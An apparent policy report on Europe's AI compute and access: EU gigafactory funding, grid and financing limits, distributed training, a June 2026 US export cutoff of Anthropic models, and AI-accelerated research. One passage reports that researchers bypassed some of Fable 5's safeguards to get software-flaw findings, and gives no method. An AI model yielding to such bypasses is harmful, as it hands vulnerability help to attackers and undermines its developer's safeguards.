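The gigafactories are the most concrete part of the plan. The EU already supports 19 "AI factories", smaller computing centres that serve researchers and companies. The most powerful of them, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Regulation 2026/150, which the EU adopted in January, allowed EuroHPC to support the much larger gigafactories. On 30 July EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven, of which four would be medium-sized and three large.

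| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion, in H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money already available | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, if the next budget allows | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

At their minimum size, the seven gigafactories would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about 40 per cent of what Colossus 2 has now, and would draw 0.93 GW. That would add less than half to Europe's total AI capacity of about 2 GW. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that they would more than double the EU's AI compute, but that is true only of the public network. At opening, the gigafactories would need only 0.12–0.27 GW.

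The consortia may install more than the minimum number of chips, because the power they are required to have could run more. If the sites matched the efficiency Epoch AI expects from the newer chips at Narvik in Norway, 0.93 GW could supply about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The rules allow a consortium to exceed the minimum by any amount, but the EU will not raise its contribution above the ceiling to help pay for the extra chips.

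The public money pays for computing time, not construction. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the new regulation allowed governments either to help buy the computing equipment or to promise to buy computing time, and that EuroHPC chose the second option. A consortium must raise the money and build the site itself. The EU and national governments then pay for a share of the site's computing time over five years. The EU's payments cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match them.

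This protects taxpayers, who pay nothing for a site that never opens, but it leaves the consortium with nearly all the early risk. The combined 34 per cent applies only to the equipment, so the consortium must fund the building, electricity and staff from other sources, as bidders complained in a report relayed by Fakti.bg.

The headline total for the gigafactories is €30 billion, of which €20 billion is supposed to come from private investors. The other €10 billion is public money, half the €20 billion the Commission originally planned, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion share is available now, and matching national contributions bring firm public commitments to about €2 billion. The EU's remaining €4 billion depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which governments have not yet agreed on.

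### Bidders, delays and doubtful demand

In 2025, the Commission expected four or five gigafactory proposals and received 77, for 60 locations, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). But those were expressions of interest, which don't commit anyone to spending money.

In October 2026 the organisers moved the deadline for formal bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none, according to sources cited in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since large consortia usually bid late. But two more delays followed. Bidders for medium sites now have until 4 February 2027, because some governments had not completed their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's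 *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders for large sites have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and hoped the projects would begin within a year. A consortium has up to 18 months to open its site after signing its contract, so if the contracts are signed in spring 2027, a site could open as late as autumn 2028. The Commission had been aiming for mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). The expansion could take up to another year after the EU finds the money for it.

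Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that eighteen EU governments have agreed to take part. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are interested in hosting the large sites. France, where Mistral is based, is in the group for medium sites and has promised to buy €100 million of computing time. The Netherlands is not on the list, although the Dutch company ASML and Mistral plan to build computing capacity of their own.

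The known bidders are mostly banks, builders and telecoms companies. Spain's consortium includes Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing, alongside the national and Catalan governments. Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain and expects its own part to cost about €4 billion, of which it would pay up to €200 million. In the Czech Republic, the broadcasting and data centre company České Radiokomunikace has signed agreements with two AI companies. Together they want tens of megawatts, so most of the capacity of a 120 MW site would still need customers.

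Bidders worry most about the shortage of European customers for training. Experts quoted by Fakti.bg also complained that the rules require an equal split between training and inference, when market demand is about 30 per cent training and 70 per cent inference. But the tender's equal split applies only to the computing time that public authorities initially buy from a medium site, half as platforms for developing models and half as ready-made AI services. The worry about demand is still well founded, because those purchases will cover less than half of the cost.

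### Chips, grid connections and electricity prices

Chip supply should not stop the gigafactories. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give consortia access to hardware, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. These letters are not orders, but the gigafactories' 0.93 GW is a tiny part of the more than 300 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts the world will add between 2027 and 2031. A chipmaker could supply that much and still fill its other customers' orders.

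Chip supply would be a serious obstacle to Europe having 15 per cent of the world's compute. Fifty-four gigawatts is almost 18 per cent of everything the world would add in those five years. Chip factories are already at full capacity, so Europe would have to compete with other buyers for these chips. American companies could bring chips with them if they built in Europe, but a European company would have to outbid them and would probably be a smaller and less familiar customer.

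Electricity connections are harder to obtain than chips. In much of Europe, a large new data centre must wait several years for a connection, and grids have little spare capacity for large new users, according to interface. The obstacle is often the local network, so a country with plenty of electricity may still be unable to deliver 150 MW to a particular site. A government can shorten the wait by moving a favoured project up the queue. Portugal did this in November, when it promised its gigafactory bid a connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes if it wins, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). That is roughly 260 MW, enough for a large site, its cooling and some growth.

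Privileges like this work for seven sites but not for 56 GW. Running constantly, 56 GW of data centres would use about 490 TWh a year, slightly more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. Europe would need new power stations and transmission lines on a scale that usually takes a decade or more to build. The forecasters suggest using former industrial sites in countries such as Germany and Poland, some of which still have gigawatt connections, and building elsewhere near Nordic hydropower, French nuclear plants and Iberian solar farms. This is sensible, but there are few such connections, and factories and power companies may want them too.

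Expensive electricity raises the annual cost of a European data centre by only about 4 to 8 per cent. A Commission report found that electricity can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States and China, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 TWh, which costs about €610 million at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. An American competitor paying a half or a third of that price would save €310–410 million a year. Building the data centre costs far more, at €27–42 billion, or €5.4–8.4 billion a year over five years.

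A company would pay that premium to open a year earlier, because idle chips lose value quickly. Governments that want more compute should therefore probably prioritise faster grid connections over electricity subsidies. For the same reason, cheap electricity would not rescue a developer that had no customers.

### Savings that do not reach AI companies

Europeans save enough to finance a frontier developer. EU households saved €1.39 trillion in 2022, compared with €840 billion in the United States, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness. A 5 GW site would cost the equivalent of 2 to 3 per cent of those EU savings each year for five years. But European households keep much of their money in bank deposits, and banks are badly suited to financing a company that may be worth €100 billion or nothing.

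American start-ups get much of their money from funds in which pension schemes invest. EU countries have less pension money to invest because most of them pay state pensions directly from current workers' contributions. Draghi reported that pension assets came to 32 per cent of GDP in the EU, compared with 142 per cent in the United States. With a GDP of €18 trillion, the EU still has about €5.8 trillion in pension assets. Investing 1 per cent of that in AI infrastructure could pay for 1.4–2.1 GW.

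Pension fund managers have good reasons to be cautious about investing in AI. They owe pensions to people who did not choose to take that risk, and many national funds are too small to employ specialists who can judge such an investment. Insurers have similar duties, and EU rules make them set aside more capital against unlisted shares than against government bonds. Looser rules and larger funds would help, but both take years, and a pension fund free to invest in AI might still prefer Nvidia to a European newcomer.

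Data centres may suit these investors better than AI developers do, because a site with a long contract from a reliable customer produces a steady income. Shares in the developers are riskier, and Europe most lacks money for that kind of investment.

The Commission's planned Sovereign Tech Equity Fund is meant to fill this gap. It would use public money to buy shares in strategic technology companies, so taxpayers would share in any profit, and would encourage private investors to join in. The Commission proposed the fund in June 2026 and began consulting governments and the European Investment Bank Group. If the fund paid a third of the cost of a 5 GW site and private investors paid the rest, the split the Commission hopes for with the gigafactories, it would need €45–70 billion for that site alone. That is at least nine times the size of the Scaleup Europe Fund, which helped to finance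 Mistral.

Governments could instead borrow jointly, as the EU did for its pandemic recovery. They could afford one developer this way, at about 0.2 per cent of GDP a year. It is much more doubtful whether 27 governments would agree to borrow that much for one company in one country.

### Whether American-owned data centres count

Europe 2031's target of 15 per cent includes any data centre in Europe, whoever owns it. That makes the target possible, because American companies have the money and the chips. But a European developer could use American-owned data centres only if the owners agreed to rent out some of their chips, and it would have to compete with those owners for grid connections.

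The gigafactories have a milder version of this problem. EuroHPC requires European control of the company that leads each consortium, and the site's core operations must remain under EU law. But large American cloud companies can be "anchor customers", which rent much of a site and make it profitable from the start. EuroHPC may exempt the services they sell from the sovereignty rules, although it still requires checks on all the site's users.

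Open Future objects that the customers big enough to fill these sites are likely to be the companies Europe wants to depend on less. The Commission's own research supports this, finding that data centre operators often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts repay their investment sooner. Consortia must plan to bring in more European customers over time, but an operator whose building is full and whose tenant pays on time has little reason to do so quickly.

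American-owned sites therefore count for serving hospitals and factories in normal times, but they count for training a European model only if contracts reserve capacity for it. A condition that reserved a tenth of the 54 GW for European developers would give them 5.4 GW, as much as the largest planned American sites. The developers would still have to pay rent, and the chips would be scattered across the continent.

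### Training one model at several sites

Having chips scattered across many sites is less of a handicap than it used to be, because data centres far apart can train one model together. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND study by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), concludes that this distributed training would greatly ease Europe's electricity shortage and political quarrels, but would not add any chips.

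In a common method called data parallelism, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites exchange the changes they have calculated and apply the average to every copy. The exchange is slow because the changes take up about as much space as the model.

Several sites training a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would need to exchange their changes to those parameters. At two bytes each, a full set of changes is about 1.3 terabytes, which would take about 11 seconds to send over a very fast link of one terabit per second. If each training step took 10 seconds and the sites exchanged changes after every step, the chips would be idle for over half the time. Exchanging changes only once every 100 steps would cut idle time to about 1 per cent, but the copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, so averaging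 them would work less well and the model might need more training to reach the same quality. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 4,800 km of optical fibre in about 24 milliseconds.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much larger system. It would divide a 10 GW training run among 23 sites, each near an existing gas power station with spare capacity, and link them with 4,800 km of fibre. Epoch AI judged this technically feasible, but it is only a design, and its average site would draw about 435 MW, nearly three times the minimum for a large gigafactory.

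Demonstrations over ordinary internet connections have been much smaller. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters using machines on three continents, but DeepSeek V3 is 67 times that size. Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centres, but it owns the fast links between them. Europe would probably have to build a network more like Google's, which would be expensive but much cheaper than the chips.

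Access to power is the strongest argument for distributed training in Europe. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele note that utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one of several gigawatts, and that the sites can queue for grid connections in several countries at once. Each site can also use less power when its local grid is strained, which may free up capacity. Governments would also find it easier to agree, because more of them would host part of the project. The study recommends that Europe map its spare grid capacity and fibre now and approve a set of sites in advance.

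By the study's count, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, compared with 1.4 million in the United States. The study's projection for 2030 is 3.2 million in Europe and at least 19.4 million in the United States. The 2026 totals must leave out most AI chips, since 1.4 million H100s would draw only about 2 GW and the world then had about 30 GW of AI capacity, but the ratio between the two regions is still informative. Even if Europe completed every confirmed and likely project and linked them all, it would have about a sixth of the US total in 2030.

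Europe could not use all the gigafactories' chips for one model either. Most chips will have paying customers, and the gigafactories need only make their "best efforts" to give a very large public training run priority. If governments could claim a third of the chips at all seven sites, and each site were the minimum size, they would have 200,000 H100-equivalents, as many as the world's largest site had in February 2025. Europe could train a respectable model with them around 2029, but a frontier model would need far more.

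### Whether waiting would be cheaper

Some Europeans would rather wait for the AI boom to end. If AI share prices fell sharply and stayed low, American companies would find it harder to raise money. They might cancel chip orders and sell unfinished data centres, and researchers whose shares had lost their value would be easier to hire. Europe could then build more cheaply, having avoided the worst investments of the boom. Similarly, after the dot-com crash of 2000, buyers bought fibre networks for a small fraction of what telecoms companies had spent on them.

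This plan is weak because the leading companies may keep expanding while Europe waits. Suppose Europe waits a year and then pays half price. If the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about 3.3 times as large by then. Matching it would cost about 1.6 times as much as before, even with the discount, though better chips would reduce the difference. Waiting saves money only if the crash also slows the leading companies, and the richest could keep building with their profits from advertising and cloud computing. A crash would also frighten European investors, who put little money into AI even during a boom.

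Chips are also a poorer bargain than fibre, which stays useful for decades. A three-year-old chip is cheap partly because a new one does the same work with much less electricity, and Europe is short of both electricity and grid connections.

Governments could prepare a few large sites now and fill them with chips when a developer needs them, at whatever chips cost by then. Permits, substations and fibre take the longest to arrange, cost little compared with chips and would be useful in other industries if demand for AI collapsed. If a government waited for that collapse before applying for a grid connection, the cheap chips might be obsolete by the time it could plug them in.

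## Whether foreign suppliers and governments can be relied on for access

If Europe does not fund its own frontier developer, it will depend on American companies and on the US government, which regulates them. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from the two most advanced Claude models, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone for almost three weeks. This is the best evidence so far of how reliable access to foreign AI is, but it is only one short episode.

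### The June 2026 cutoff

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to ordinary customers. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

The US Commerce Department's letter arrived that Friday at 5:21 pm in Washington (11:21 pm in Brussels). It barred foreign nationals from both models wherever they lived, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers the same day and left its other models running.

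Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to point out flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same flaws when Anthropic later tested them. The government took the matter more seriously and imposed export controls. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, as Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Nearly 80 security executives and experts then signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that they took the best tools away from the people who defend computer systems.

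On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described the first of these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and it was available worldwide again the next day.

The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. It promised US agencies earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious misuse, and staff and compute for joint research. Howard Lutnick,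 the Commerce Secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Public accounts of the talks mention no European government, although European customers also got the model back in a slightly more restrictive form.

### How a rule about nationality became a worldwide shutdown

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export office tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that the public saw the text only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Ordinary licence applications also go through the departments of State, Defense and Energy, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export office, told a congressional committee in July that "is informed" letters do not need those departments'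 formal approval (S&P Global, 2026). This helps explain how the government could act so fast.

Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The order therefore applied to a French engineer in San Francisco as much as to one in Paris. A company can guess a user's location from an internet address, but not their nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately, so it could comply only by shutting everyone out.

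A company that had recorded its users' nationality could cut off only the foreigners next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, already advises businesses to identify which of their staff are foreign nationals and which models those employees can access. If such checks become routine, a cutoff will disrupt American users much less, and they will have less reason to complain.

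The legal basis for the order was doubtful. The Commerce Department relied on a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also relied on a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, which it stretched to cover every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The export office had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the office power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

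Harvard Law Review makes a similar argument. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the technology. The government's best reply is probably that access can transfer some of a model's ability through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on huge numbers of another model's answers. But the export rules do not treat a finished program as a deemed export merely because a skilled programmer could laboriously reconstruct its source code, and distillation is a comparable case.

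Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so a court may never settle the question. Even a victory in court would come too late for most customers, because a company that receives such an order will usually obey it before a court rules on it. Anthropic obeyed even though it thought the order was a mistake.

### What European users lost

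Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few Europeans can have come to depend on it. They could still use Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best general model, and competing models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For 18 days, most of them had to use a slightly weaker model instead of the best one.

Some organisations had more trouble than that. If a company's software switched automatically to the newest Claude model, its customer service tool or programming assistant could have stopped working. Moving to another model can take time. A bank, for example, may first have to check where the new supplier stores data and whether the model passes the bank's own tests. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said that British companies had been testing the model and hospitals piloting it. There seems to be no public estimate of the interruption's cost in Europe.

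Politicians reacted mostly to what it implied about the future. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

### The limits on GPT-5.6

The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reported. Mayer Brown describes what is apparently the same case without naming the company. It says a developer announced on 26 June that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would first release them to a small group whose members the government knew. The developer called this a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks. The government later withdrew the restrictions, according to The Record.

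This did less immediate harm than the Fable order, since nobody lost a service they were already using, but it may be the more likely pattern. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree with it on the first "trusted partners". Such a request needs no licence rule or published reason, and a European customer would find it hard to challenge in court. European companies might get each new model some weeks after their American competitors.

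The arrangement is less voluntary than it looks. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the government has tools to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow it.

### The wait for Mythos

European authorities had been trying to get access to Mythos since April, when Anthropic announced the model's hacking abilities. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen, asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, receive the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. At the end of May, it told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

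Negotiating the details took more than three more months. Agence Europe reported that one question was how to keep the model secure on the European side. Another, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, was how much access Anthropic would have to EU computer systems when European bodies used Mythos. Both were reasonable concerns, so Anthropic was probably not responsible for the whole delay. US export controls then interrupted the talks. After lifting them, the US government remained involved in deciding which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

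The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then the agency also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The two companies are under the same government but treated the agency very differently, so a supplier's own policy clearly affects access.

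ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly did not receive Mythos 5.1 either, even though Britain's technical skill had helped the institute become one of the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

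The Commission said in the spring that its enforcement powers under the AI Act would secure access to Mythos if necessary. It has not said whether those powers, which took effect on 2 August, made any difference to access. They let the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, but do not entitle a hospital or power company to use it.

### How much the cutoff proves

People who want Europe to own frontier AI see the June cutoff as proof that Europe can't rely on foreign access. A foreign government ended Europeans' access within hours through a confidential letter to one company, and Europe's governments had no part in the decision. The same government can do it again. Noqta (2026), a Tunisian website, reports that Lutnick warned in his letter lifting the controls that they could return if "circumstances change". That report is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with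 what Kessler told Congress.

Others can point out that the June interruption was short, affected Americans too and left nearly all AI services running. It is only weak evidence, though, that American companies' need for foreign customers will always bring access back. Anthropic had a strong interest in selling its best product again, which may be why it agreed to so much so quickly. But public accounts attribute the reversal to the new safeguards and commitments, and none establishes that lost sales changed the government's decision.

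The government's dispute was also with Anthropic, over a security problem that engineers could fix in two weeks, and was not an attempt to pressure Europe. A cutoff during a quarrel over trade or Greenland would have no technical fix, and Washington might keep it in place until European governments gave way. The June episode therefore shows how quickly access can end, but it provides very little evidence about how long a cutoff meant to pressure Europe would last.

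A ban would also do more damage in a few years if AI agents ran hospital administration or managed power grids. American companies would then earn more from Europe and lobby harder against a ban, but European governments would be under more pressure to accept Washington's terms.

Short interruptions in access to the newest models now look fairly likely to happen again, but nothing that happened in June makes a long cutoff from all American AI look likely. An organisation can get through an interruption of a few weeks with an older model or a second supplier. Europe would need its own chips to get through a cutoff of a few years, along with either a competent AI developer or good open-weight models.

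### Five ways to lose access

A government order is only one way Europeans could lose access to foreign AI. European strategies most often propose two protections, contracts and data centres in Europe, but these work much better against some causes of lost access than others.

| How access fails | Example from 2026 | Whether a contract helps | Whether hosting in Europe helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government forbids it | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | Hardly, since the supplier must obey | Not legally, though it gives Europe something to bargain with |
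| A company decides not to sell | ENISA's wait for Mythos | Yes, if it covers future models | Only as a bargaining tool |
| There is too little compute | Limits on Fable 5 use in July | Yes, if it reserves capacity | Yes, if the chips are reserved for Europeans |
| The price rises | Extra charges for Fable 5 after 7 July | Yes, until it expires | Very little |
| The developer keeps its best model for itself | An unreleased OpenAI research model | Only if the company promises unreleased models | No |

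Hosting Fable in Europe would not have kept it running there in June. The order required a licence for exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A German company could not have used a copy of Fable on a server in Frankfurt without a licence. The German government could have tried to force the data centre to keep operating, but Anthropic would probably have controlled the software and would have faced penalties in the United States if it had helped.

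A contract cannot prevent a US government order, but it can soften the effects. It could require a supplier to keep its previous model available for two years and to make switching back easy, which would have been enough in June. Buying from two American companies protects well against a decision by one of them, but less well against Washington, which restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month.

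Contracts are most useful when the risk is that a company itself will choose to withhold access, but they have to cover models that do not exist yet. A promise of access to Mythos 5 would not have given ENISA access to Mythos 5.1. Companies will be reluctant to promise a future model before they know how dangerous it is. A more realistic clause would guarantee Europeans the same treatment as comparable American customers, which is what Schnitzer's group wants in return for hosting.

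Anthropic mildly rationed Fable 5 when the model returned. Many subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. Anthropic did not attribute the limits to a chip shortage, and they did not single out Europeans. In a real shortage, a supplier might serve its largest customers first, or its government might order it to serve Americans first. Reserved chips in Europe would help in the first case, but would help in the second only if the order did not cover them.

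A fixed-price contract protects customers from price increases until it expires. After that, they depend on competition between suppliers to keep prices down. Moving the chips to Europe does not change who sets the price.

Access is hardest to secure when a developer keeps its best model for its own research. Equal treatment with other customers doesn't help Europeans if no one can buy the model. European governments could still ask to inspect it. Anthropic let the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but listed no EU body among the testers. Inspection would give Europe some warning of what was coming, but it would not let European companies use the model to compete with its owner.

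### Chinese suppliers

Chinese AI is not a safe alternative to American AI, because Beijing also restricts exports. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to the technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports of chips from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Within weeks, European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production.

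China could cut off an online AI service just as quickly, and it could stop its companies from publishing the new open-weight models that Europe would need as a fallback.

### The Commission's response

The European Commission published its action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July, six days after Fable returned. In it, the Commission warned that Europe risks remaining a user of systems that others can "suddenly switch off". Its main proposal on access is a European Blueprint, which the Commission and ENISA are to write by the end of 2026. The Blueprint will explain how companies should give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities, which organisations should qualify and how they must keep the models secure. The Commission also wants companies to tell Europeans about restricted releases early enough for them to apply for access in time.

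The blueprint is meant to include contingency measures for when a company or a foreign government withdraws a model, but the plan does not specify them. June suggests some useful ones, such as choosing a substitute model for each critical service and completing the legal and security checks before anyone needs it. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, similarly advises companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable as they would for other business interruptions.

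For frontier AI in general use, the plan only calls for exploring joint purchases with EU governments. These would not protect against an American export order, because the order would bind the supplier regardless of how many governments had signed the contract.

The blueprint will be guidance without legal force. It will put no new obligations on AI companies, and Virkkunen told reporters that the plan would come with no new legislation, according to The Record. Companies may follow it anyway, since a single European procedure would be simpler than separate talks with 27 governments. But the US government can ignore it, as can any company that wants to withhold a model. The blueprint also covers only cybersecurity, so it will not help a hospital that loses the model it uses to read scans.

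By early December 2026 there was no sign of a published blueprint, and the European Commission's page on the plan still described the blueprint as future work. The Commission also promised a secure platform, due by the end of the year, where power companies and public authorities can test AI on copies of their systems. Participants will have to arrange their own access to the AI models.

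## What being behind would cost Europe in growth, defence and security

European developers were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in 2025, and European customers sometimes get new American models later than Americans do. The harm from that delay depends on what people use the AI for. A hospital that gets a better scan-reading model nine months late loses nine months of benefit and then catches up. For a bank, the harm might be lasting, because criminals with a better model could steal its customers' data in the meantime.

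### Whether a lead fades or grows

AI capability could be measured by the length of the tasks an AI can finish. If capability doubles every four months and Europe is nine months behind, the leader is ahead by 2.25 doublings, or a factor of about 5. If it doubles every two months, the same lag is 4.5 doublings, or a factor of about 23. An AI that finishes tasks 23 times as long can do whole projects that the other AI cannot, though it isn't 23 times as useful to everyone.

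The lag can also grow. If the leader speeds up to one doubling every two months while Europe still takes four, then after a year the leader will have doubled six times and Europe three, and the gap will have grown from a factor of 5 to a factor of 38. At its own pace, Europe would then need another 21 months to reach the level the leader had at the end of that year.

This could happen if AI speeds up AI research, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. As 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains, a company hands much of its coding and experimentation to its best model, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, which speeds up the one after it. A developer nine months behind has weaker models to do this work, and a European developer also has fewer chips for them to use.

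OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives unusually direct evidence about the pace of progress. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its "loss" falls as its predictions improve. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had 0.91. A newer model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 per cent, and the newest of the three gave it 47 per cent. A modest improvement in prediction can therefore bring very large changes in what a model can do.

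*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old pace and just under one at the new pace. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, which would take about five or six months from 0.76 at the new pace. A developer nine months behind would therefore still lack the previous set of abilities when the next one appeared.

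The acceleration does not prove that AI is now driving its own progress. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI helped design its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems with larger training runs and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* gives this some support by noting that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's gains in those years came mainly from later stages of training, which loss does not measure. Anthropic's chief scientist makes the same point about reinforcement learning in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The sevenfold figure therefore shows that one part of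 AI development has sped up a great deal, perhaps temporarily.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides stronger evidence about the role of AI, because its researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. It estimates that Anthropic now advances about twice as fast as before. The speed-up was 1.9 times on the company's own index of test scores, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the tests, and drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic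 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's researchers saw results for three models better than any Anthropic had released at the time. A European company with full access to Anthropic's products would therefore still have been using weaker AI for its research than Anthropic's staff used.

### How quickly others catch up

Ideas in AI have usually spread within months, which limits how far a leader can pull ahead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and traced it to reasoning models. But DeepSeek published a comparable reasoning model four months after OpenAI announced the first one.

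Leading companies may be getting better at keeping their methods secret. Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence from the public version of its assessment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish evidently thinks rivals could use the methods if they knew them, so Europe might still gain a lot from a leak or from hiring people who know them.

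A copied method may also be worth less to a developer with fewer chips, because many methods bring large gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this is a small obstacle to runaway progress at the leading companies. It is a bigger problem for a European developer, which could learn everything its rivals know and still fall further behind.

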